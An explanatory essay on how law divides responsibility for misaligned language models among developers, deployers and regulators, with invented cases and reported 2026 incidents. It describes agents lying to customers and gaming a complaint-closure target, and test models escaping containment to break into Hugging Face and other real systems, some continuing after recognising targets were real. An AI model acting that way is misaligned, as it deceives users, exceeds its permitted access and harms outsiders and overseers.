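# Dividing responsibility for misaligned language models among developers, deployers and regulators

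## Misaligned behaviour and the parties behind a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Hospitals, banks, courts and public offices now use such programs, and many businesses let them answer customers, change records and send payments. Sometimes a model causes harm by doing something that neither its developer nor the business using it wanted. Dividing responsibility means deciding who should have prevented the harm, who should have noticed it and who pays for the damage. This is hard partly because no single organisation decides how a model behaves.

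### From training data to a working agent

A model's developer, the organisation that trains it, makes the earliest choices. Its staff collect a very large body of text, choose the model's size and run the first round of training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts that text well. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer conservatively estimate that a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 costs around one hundred million dollars, which few companies can afford.

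After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow requests. The developer therefore trains it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, people or other programs score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever writes the scoring rules strongly influences what the finished model will do, including behaviour the rules reward by accident. The developer also decides what to test for and when to release the model.

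Other organisations then adapt the model. Some fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's past correspondence. Hacker and colleagues describe firms that do this with their own engineers, firms that hire an integration partner, and software vendors such as Salesforce and SAP that build models into products they already sell.

Much adaptation does not change the model's weights. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Retrieval searches a company's documents and gives the model passages to use in its answer. A model becomes an agent when it has access to software functions, such as one that issues refunds. Somebody has to decide which functions it gets, what spending limit applies, and whether a person must approve an action before it is carried out.

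Who is responsible for a model's misaligned behaviour depends on the supply chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes companies that build their own systems, companies that send requests to another firm's model through an API (a connection to that firm's servers), and companies that have a supplier build or fine-tune a system for them. Real products often mix these. In one of Brown's examples, a British hospital buys a tool that looks for signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The tool's maker bought the voice recognition model that lets doctors dictate comments from another company, which the hospital's staff may never have heard of.

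Developers keep changing weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, and downstream businesses change their document collections and instructions, as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, which reviews 122 studies on accountability for language models. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

### The parties and their legal names

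Chaturvedi and colleagues sort the people and organisations involved into providers, integrators, deployers and overseers, and then divide these groups further. The table below follows their breakdown and adds the nearest term in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The third column lists records that somebody could use to make each party explain what it did. For the regulator, it lists the instruments the regulator can use on others.

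| Party | What it decides or does | Records or instruments | Nearest EU term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, alignment, release | Model card, evaluation reports, disclosures about systemic risk | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Fine-tuning party | Adaptation to a field, safety patches | Fine-tuning records, notes on how behaviour has drifted | Provider or deployer, depending on the change |
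| Integrator | Prompts, retrieval, tools, guardrails | Application logs, design rationale, sources retrieved | Downstream provider |
| Deployer | Policy, staff roles, review duties, power to override | Governance policy, role allocation, audit trails | Deployer |
| Professional working with the output | Wording of requests, interpretation, judgement | Review records, sign-off | Usually none separate from the deployer |
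| User or affected person | Reliance on the output, action taken on it | Terms of use, reported harms, complaints | None for private use |
| Regulator | Risk classification, assessment, monitoring | Audits, sanctions, mandatory reporting | Market surveillance authority, AI Office |

Suppose a furniture retailer's website runs a sales agent bought from a software vendor, which built the agent on a large developer's model. The vendor is the integrator, the retailer is the deployer and the customer chatting with the agent is the user. None of the four sees the whole system. The developer does not know what the retailer has told the agent to do, and the retailer does not know what the developer rewarded in training.

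The table has no row for outside evaluators, who test models they neither built nor sell. California gave them a small place in law with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The EU has "notified bodies", officially designated organisations that test, certify and inspect. They check high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, which is narrower than looking for anything a model might do wrong.

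Legal terms for these parties are not fully consistent. *Article 3*, the European Commission's definitions page for the AI Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. If the furniture retailer commissioned its agent and launched it under its own brand, it could be a provider without having trained anything. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. "Operator" covers both, along with product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. Some US bills use "operator" for the deployer alone.

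American definitions also differ from one another. The *AI LEAD Act*, an unenacted bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates such a system, even for personal purposes, so the bill would cover private users whom the EU definition excludes.

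The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) counts component makers as developers if they intended the component for a system that the law covers. It covers only systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care, so it probably wouldn't cover the retailer's sales agent. The narrower SB 53 applies to frontier developers, who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It creates no deployer role and uses "deploy" to mean a developer making a model available to others.

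### Misalignment, misuse and plain error

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and its user did not intend and would not approve. "User" here includes both the business that gives the model its instructions and the person typing. The definition covers means because a model can pursue the correct goal by bad methods. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses such agents, for example one that acts recklessly on behalf of someone who cannot bear to be late.

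Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It can happen with a model that does exactly as its user asks, and a more obedient model may be easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think a technique need not do so in principle. Their subject is future, generally intelligent systems, but the distinction between misuse and misalignment also applies to chatbots, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

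Plain error is a third category, and even a model with perfect aims would sometimes be wrong. The most common kind in language models is the hallucination, a fluent statement unsupported by the model's input, the documents it retrieved or the facts of the world. Hallucination rates have fallen from release to release, but Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a model whose probabilities match its training data must hallucinate at a minimum rate, which is tied to the share of facts that appear only once in that data.

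*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines misalignment more narrowly, as a system *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent. Harm that the system causes without realising it counts as a mistake. A fourth category, structural risk, covers harm that arises from many systems and organisations interacting, with no single one at fault. The researchers acknowledge that their definition covers only some of what others call alignment problems. How much the word "knowingly" matters depends on the case, as four invented examples show.

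#### An agent deceives a customer to meet a sales target

The furniture retailer tells its agent to sell forty extended warranties a week. The agent tells a customer that the law requires one with every sofa, although the product documents it was given describe the warranty as optional. This is misalignment on either definition, because the retailer set the sales target but nobody asked the agent to lie, and the documents are evidence that it had the correct information. If the retailer had written the false claim into the system prompt, it would have been misusing the agent.

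#### A user asks for malware

If a user asks a model for a program that will lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom, and the model writes it, this is misuse. The developer may well have trained the model to refuse such requests, so something also went wrong on the developer's side. Read literally, the DeepMind definition could count this as misalignment too, because the model arguably knew it was acting against the developer's intent. DeepMind avoids the overlap by asking whether the harm is driven by the user, which makes it misuse, or by the AI system, which makes it misalignment. The broader definition also excludes this case from misalignment, since it requires that the user did not want the outcome, and this user did.

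#### A chatbot invents a refund policy

A customer asks a retailer's agent how long she has to return a table. The retailer allows fourteen days, but no one has put that into the system, and the agent answers sixty. This is an error, because the agent was trying to answer the question and got it wrong. If the agent had retrieved the fourteen-day policy and overstated the period to close a sale, this would be misaligned behaviour, as with the warranties. The customer cannot tell which happened, because she sees only the false answer and cannot infer its cause from how confidently it is worded.

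#### An agent breaks a rule because its instructions rewarded doing so

The retailer also has an agent for complaints. Its instructions set a target for complaints closed per hour, but allow it to close a complaint only after the customer confirms that the problem is solved. The agent closes complaints without asking customers, and its hourly closure rate is very high.

The agent's behaviour would count as misalignment under *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose, among the causes of misalignment, regardless of what the system knew. On DeepMind's test, the answer depends on whether the agent knowingly went against what people wanted. It appears to have done so if its log records that the customer had not confirmed and that the rule forbade closing the complaint. If the instructions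 put the target first, or left the conflict open, the agent may have followed a fair reading of them, and the harm is then closer to a mistake.

Another possibility is that the retailer got what it asked for. A manager who sees implausibly good figures every week and never looks into them has arguably approved of how the agent gets them. On that view, the model did nothing that its user "would not approve", and the fault is in the instructions.

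The choice of label matters because each one points to a different decision by a different party. Calling the behaviour misalignment draws attention to training, while blaming bad instructions draws it to the retailer or the vendor. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's account of a discussion among industry, government and academia in Singapore, reports that developers want to avoid significant liability for what deployers do, and that deployers want to avoid it for factors outside their control. The two sides are therefore unlikely to agree on what to call the complaints agent. The evidence that might settle the matter is also split, since the developer holds the training records and parties further down the chain hold the prompts and logs.

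Legislators have mostly avoided choosing a label. The bill before the U.S. Congress defines a product's "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so an injured person would not have to prove what goal the model had. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers any malfunction that leads to death, serious damage to property or certain other harms, whatever the cause. The EU term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any predictable use outside the intended purpose, even if the use is innocent.

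SB 53 comes closer to the narrow idea of misalignment. One type of "critical safety incident" under the law is a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The warranty-selling agent would not qualify, because it deceived a customer rather than its developer.

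### Duties before harm and liability after it

An obligation requires a party to do something, such as test a model or publish a document, and the party can breach it without hurting anyone. SB 53 consists largely of obligations. According to the text AGORA reproduces, large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Although reporting follows an incident, it counts as an obligation because its purpose is to warn the authorities, not to compensate anyone.

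Liability arises when someone has suffered a loss. The AI LEAD Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would let injured people sue a developer, and in some circumstances a deployer, for damages. Under the bill, a product that broke an applicable safety regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks that regulation addresses. A company whose product complied could still owe compensation if the product were found defective.

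Suits of this kind fall under civil law, which usually aims to compensate for a loss. Regulatory responsibility is owed to a public authority, which can investigate and impose penalties whether or not a victim comes forward. The Colorado General Assembly chose only regulatory enforcement, so the state attorney general enforces the act and private individuals cannot sue under it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

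In the EU the fines are much larger, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues give, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Criminal responsibility means prosecution by the state and punishment on conviction. One act can bring all three kinds of responsibility at once. For example, from 2 December 2026 the EU prohibits using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The new regulatory penalties apply alongside national criminal law and individuals' own remedies, subject to the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same conduct.

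A deployer breaches this prohibition only by using the system for the purpose of making such images, so a business whose model produces one by accident is not in breach. The provider can be in breach without intending to produce such images, if the output was foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacked reasonable safeguards against it.

Criminal law is the hardest area of law to apply to misalignment. California's legislature defined catastrophic risk to include conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". It presumably added that condition because criminal law punishes people and companies, and a model is neither. If no person behind the model had the intent or carelessness that the offence requires, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. This is one form of what lawyers and philosophers call a responsibility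 gap.

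## When no one is legally answerable

Prosecutions and compensation claims both need a defendant. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which a machine does harm and no one can be held responsible. According to Krook's summary of the idea in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but they lack control over a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that sometimes no one is responsible for what it does.

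Krook applies this to AI agents, mostly under UK criminal law. In his main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through freelance websites to register the company and organise meetings. Weeks later the user discovers, with horror, what the agent has built. The argument that nobody is guilty has four premises:

1. The agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it.
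2. The developer did not foresee what the agent would do.
3. The user did not intend it.
4. The relevant law punishes only those who foresaw or intended the act.

The hired workers may also escape liability. Criminal law has long excused an "innocent agent", someone who carries out part of a crime without knowing it. Krook cites an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, and the wife went free. Responsibility normally passes to whoever made the plan, but in the pyramid scheme the planner is software.

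### The testing incidents of 2026

The argument sounded rather hypothetical until July 2026, when several OpenAI models got out of an environment where the company was testing how well they could break into computer systems. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account on another, unnamed service. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*.

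Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more intrusions, which it disclosed on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In the first, a Claude model attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the system was real but carried on. In the second, a model published malicious software on the open internet. A security company ran the software, which also ran on 14 other real systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised an internet-facing application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

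Anthropic had told all these models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first search had missed. It described this incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

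In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### The model is not a legal person

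This correctly describes current law. Legislators could change it, as they did for companies, but Krook doubts that punishing an agent would achieve anything. If a court shut down one running copy, the user could open another. If it banned the whole model, it would also penalize every copy that had done nothing wrong.

An AI system is not a legal person, but someone can still be liable for harm it causes, just as a keeper can be liable when a dog bites. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The injured person must still prove the rest of the case. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a Stanford white paper by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap.

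In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. The case was comparatively easy because Google both built and ran the system.

### The developer did not foresee the act

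In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if the exact sequence of events was a surprise. Negligence therefore does not require that anyone at OpenAI predicted its models would enter Hugging Face's servers, and presumably nobody did.

The developers had a good deal of warning about the kind of harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its incidents and the UK incident on poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both issues in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. That admission would be very useful to a claimant, although describing a tendency is not the same as predicting an attack on outsiders.

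OpenAI's warnings came from inside the company. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and passing messages through an unauthorised channel. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Axios reports that OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. The company concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier, "with the benefit of hindsight". A court would look closely at that qualification, because negligence depends on what was reasonable at the time.

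Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it is described. Anyone could foresee that an AI system might do something bad, and if that were enough, developers would be liable for almost everything. At the other extreme, no one could have foreseen that a model would take four code repositories from Hugging Face. A fairer description lies somewhere between, perhaps that a model may attack real systems when its safeguards are reduced, it has a task it cannot solve and it has a route to the internet. *Position*, a paper on AI agents and liability, proposes using existing technical research to define categories of foreseeable harm, which would leave lawyers less room to argue over the description.

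A developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results creates evidence that future claimants can use against it, while one that tests little can plead ignorance. Negligence law partly corrects for this because courts consider what a reasonable developer would have known, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect that more frequent incidents would make such breaches easier to call foreseeable, which would weaken the excuse further.

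### The user did not intend it

In the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, the developer was also the user, since its own staff or contractors set the task. In the gap argument, the developer and user are two different people, each lacking part of what the law requires. In each case here, one company trained the model, reduced its safeguards, chose the task and was responsible for containing it. It is hard to see who else could be at fault, apart from the firm that supplied the test environment.

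The premise is more convincing for ordinary customers. Krook points out that a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. Even a user who intends no crime may be negligent, however, if they give an agent a credit card and a vague instruction to make money, then ignore it for weeks. Krook expects such negligence claims to become easier to make as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

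### The law requires foresight or intent

Most serious crimes fit this premise. According to Just Security, an online law journal, most ordinary US criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted "knowingly", which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal.

In civil law, by contrast, a negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss. It does not require intent. Under one well-known test, which Krook mentions and calls debated, a defendant is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Krook reads B as the expected benefit of the activity, and worries that developers will argue that a cure for cancer outweighs almost any damage.

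In the usual American version, however, B is the cost of the precaution that would have prevented the harm, which is much smaller. Anthropic says that checking all routes to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A court would weigh the cost of these precautions against the risk to outsiders, and would hardly consider the future of medicine.

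A developer might argue that it followed normal practice. English law gives professionals a defence if a responsible body of their peers would have acted the same way and the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within weeks of each other that their models had entered real systems during tests, so poor containment may well have been normal practice, though that would not make it logical.

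Strict liability can make someone legally answerable even when no one acted with intent or carelessness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to adopt it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He was testifying on 30 September 2026 at a hearing on "rogue" AI attacks, held by a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Ohm also said that the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations. He pointed to state tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) and to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices.

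These positions are compatible. A judge can probably find a way to hold a careless developer liable under existing principles, but only after harm has occurred, and the victim must prove the carelessness. Strict liability would remove the need for that proof and would also apply to careful developers. Hawley's position was closer to fault-based liability. He said that AI agents are products, and that the people who make them "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible. He had announced a bill to that effect the day before.

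Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more pessimistic about current law. He told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, but that existing law might hold nobody responsible for it (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil's claim is easiest to defend where everyone involved took reasonable care. If a human employee breaks into a rival's computers as part of the job, the employer may have to pay even if it supervised the employee properly, because it answers for the employee's wrong. An AI agent cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense, so its developer or user may have nothing to answer for. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to the law.

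Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks the problem is smaller, arguing in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI largely fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that complex systems, and systems whose benefits go to third parties, cause distinctive difficulties, but he wants targeted refinements to tort law rather than an overhaul. Weil and Herbosch may disagree less than it seems, since cases the law doesn't cover can exist but be rare. How rare they are matters a great deal to the current US administration, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that existing liability laws will keep AI safe more effectively than new rules, and they can do so only where they apply.

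### Intent in US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly exploited an unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems would certainly be committing a crime under the Act. Liability is less clear when an autonomous agent does this, because the Act's central offence is *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. Even its provision on reckless damage requires the access itself to be intentional. Private claimants must also show a violation of the Act, so the intent requirement applies in civil cases.

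OpenAI intended to run a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it connected its models to the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Anthropic intended its models to break into computers, but only simulated ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, TechCentral.ie reported. But a person who breaks into a system out of curiosity also lacks malice and still breaks the law. The missing element appears to be a human decision to enter Hugging Face's systems.

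While attacking Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." Such a note from an employee would be strong evidence of guilty knowledge, but from an agent it shows at most what the software had registered. As far as the published account shows, no person at OpenAI had read it at the time. Prosecutors can sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but only when someone deliberately chose not to find out, whereas OpenAI describes staff who misjudged the warnings they had.

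Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the ruling as possibly giving developers some protection.

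Suppose the furniture retailer's complaints agent breaks into a courier's computers to find out what happened to a lost table. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the developer may not have accessed the computers. The retailer may have, but it did not intend to, since it only asked the agent to resolve a complaint and never imagined a break-in. The courier may therefore have no claim under the Act against either company.

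That is an extrapolation, and the ruling may not apply that broadly. The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the court decided only whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers on the facts before it. The court did not decide whether a developer could be liable in tort for its agent, or rule that a developer can never access a computer through an agent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also had no customer to whom a court could attribute the access.

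*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a similar problem. It notes that the UK's hacking law dates from 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm should be an offence.

### Harm before release

An offence of that kind might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, depending on the meaning of "release". The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to offer to the public. It got out of its test environment without anyone releasing it.

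Many rules apply only once a company sells a product or puts it into use. The EU AI Act defines a provider this way and generally exempts testing before that point, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory test that accidentally becomes a real-world one doesn't fit clearly into either category. Product liability usually requires the manufacturer to have supplied the product to someone. The research model had no buyers, so Hugging Face was neither a buyer nor a bystander injured by a buyer's copy.

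These rules made sense when unfinished products were harmless. A model under test can now do serious damage. It may be more dangerous than the version on sale, because testers switch off safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges that switching them off is safe only if the test is properly contained. California's SB 53 partly avoids the problem because it defines frontier developers by the models they train.

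Negligence has no such trigger, so a company can owe a duty of care to outsiders while it is experimenting, as a chemical manufacturer does. But many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, and most of the loss from a computer intrusion may be staff time, investigators' fees and replacing credentials. A hospital whose patients were injured would have a stronger claim than a software company that had spent a month cleaning up.

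### Missing law, unsettled law and missing evidence

People use "gap" for several different problems that are easily confused, as Krook's figures show. He sets out five scenarios with four parties in each, and finds that a party is not liable in nine of the 20 outcomes. Five of those nine are the AI agent, which could never be liable. Another is a user with a false identity, whom the law might well hold liable if the police could find them. A true gap exists only if no party in the same scenario would be liable even when all the facts are known. On Krook's account of the pyramid scheme, there is such a gap in criminal law if the hired workers knew nothing. There may also have been one under the CFAA at Hugging Face. In civil law, a gap is likely only where everyone took reasonable care or negligence does not cover that kind of loss.

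Often somebody is probably liable, but no court has decided who. Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice that the test machines were online. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that does not settle who would owe damages. In the UK institute's test, a public body switched on the internet access and a private company had trained the model. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on who must pay for what a rogue agent does, or on how careful companies have to be. A court ruling could resolve this without new legislation.

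A victim can also have a good claim but be unable to prove it. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three organisations, and the two it initially reached had not noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known there was anyone to sue. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as responsible until five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. The best evidence of what happened was in OpenAI's records. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that make agents' actions traceable, before courts have to improvise. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning.

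Some victims will not want to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its help, and OpenAI invited Hugging Face to join its private model-evaluation programme. Public authorities can still act if the victim doesn't sue. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, and other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

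## Reasons to share responsibility or to place it on one party

A responsibility gap leaves a victim with nobody to hold responsible. Often, though, several parties could each have prevented the harm. The developer could have trained the model differently, the vendor could have given it fewer tools, and the business using it could have checked the model's work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

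Lawmakers can divide responsibility among several parties or place it on one, and they can choose differently for obligations and for liability. For example, a law could require everyone in the value chain to take precautions but let the victim sue only one of them. It helps to consider the two separately, because a good argument for sharing obligations may be a poor one for sharing liability.

### Control, knowledge, benefit and ability to pay

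In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) gives two grounds for making a party liable without proof of fault: the party can control the system and profits from it. Other writers add the party's knowledge of the risk and its ability to pay.

Control is the most intuitive of these reasons, since it makes little sense to blame people for what they could not change. But more than one party usually has some control. When the furniture retailer's agent lied to a customer about warranties, the developer had chosen training that did not prevent the model from lying, and the retailer had set the sales target. If either had chosen differently, the customer would probably have heard the truth.

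Knowledge is split too, and not always in the same way as control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is part of an agent with particular tools in a particular business. Companies further down the chain depend on the developer to tell them about the model's limitations. The retailer can switch its agent off at any time but may not know that it has a reason to. Unlike the other three, knowledge is fairly easy to pass on, so where one party lacks it, the obvious remedy is to make the other disclose it.

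The benefit ground rests on an old legal maxim that whoever takes the advantages of a thing should bear its disadvantages. In the warranty case, it would place most of the responsibility on the retailer, which keeps the revenue from the warranties while the developer earns a small usage fee. It gives odd results when a developer releases its model's weights for free, because that developer made every training decision but may earn nothing from any particular use.

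Ability to pay is usually a reason to place responsibility on the large developer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a suggestion that companies such as OpenAI and Tesla should be liable because they can better absorb losses or spread them over many customers. Ability to pay matters regardless of who was at fault, because a victim gains little from winning against a defendant who cannot pay.

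Suppose a bank downloads a start-up's free model and uses it to answer complaints about loans. The start-up knows how it trained the model, but the bank profits from it and has the money to compensate victims. Both have had some control over the model, though the start-up lost its control when the bank downloaded the weights. No formula ranks the four grounds. Someone who mainly wants victims compensated will care most about ability to pay, while someone who mainly wants fewer accidents will care more about control and knowledge.

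### The least-cost avoider

People who would place responsibility on one party can choose that party with a test from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that, subject to the demands of justice, accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, now usually called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent. If the precautions cost more, it will pay for the accidents and carry on, which on this view is the right outcome.

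The test takes in both control and knowledge, since a party without them can avoid harm only at great expense. Who profits doesn't matter.

The party best placed to bear responsibility for a language model is often the developer, and Trout cites several economic analyses that reach this conclusion. In those analyses, the operator can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between the developer's knowledge and the operator's grows. A developer can also make a fix once and deliver it to every customer.

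The test identifies only one party, but sometimes two should act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rules exempt will tend to invest too little in preventing it. In its example, an employee who approves an agent's last step may be blamed for the result, while the designer of the faulty memory or retrieval component is not.

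### An example with two precautions

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 2% chance per deployment of a failure that costs $2 million. The expected loss is $40,000 per deployment. The developer can fix part of the problem in training for $3,000 per deployment. The deployer can limit what the agent is allowed to do, which costs $8,000 in staff time and lost convenience.

| Precautions | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total expected cost |
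|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Developer's fix | 0.8% | $16,000 | $3,000 | $19,000 |
| Deployer's limits | 1% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| Both | 0.3% | $6,000 | $11,000 | $17,000 |

If only one party could act, it should be the developer, whose fix is cheaper and prevents more failures. A court that made the developer pay for every failure would get the fix, at a total cost of $19,000. Adding the deployer's limits would bring the total down to $17,000, the lowest possible, because they cost $8,000 and reduce the expected loss by another $10,000 by catching some failures that the fix misses. It is therefore a mistake to look for a single least-cost avoider, since the cheapest way to avoid the harm requires both parties to act.

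This depends on the price of the limits. If they cost more than $10,000, they cost more than they save, and the developer's fix alone is best. At $12,000, using both precautions would bring the total to $21,000. Limits might well cost that much if an employee had to approve everything the agent did. Two deployers of the same model could therefore need different rules.

The developer's advantage also depends on how many customers it has. A $3 million fix costs $3,000 per deployment if there are a thousand deployments, but $30,000 if there are a hundred. At $30,000, the fix isn't worth making, and relying on the deployer's limits alone is the best option.

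If the developer were liable for everything, the two companies might resolve this between themselves. The developer could offer the deployer a $9,000 discount for adopting the limits and still be $1,000 better off. That might work with a few large customers, but a developer with many thousands of them would struggle to check that each one had kept its limits switched on.

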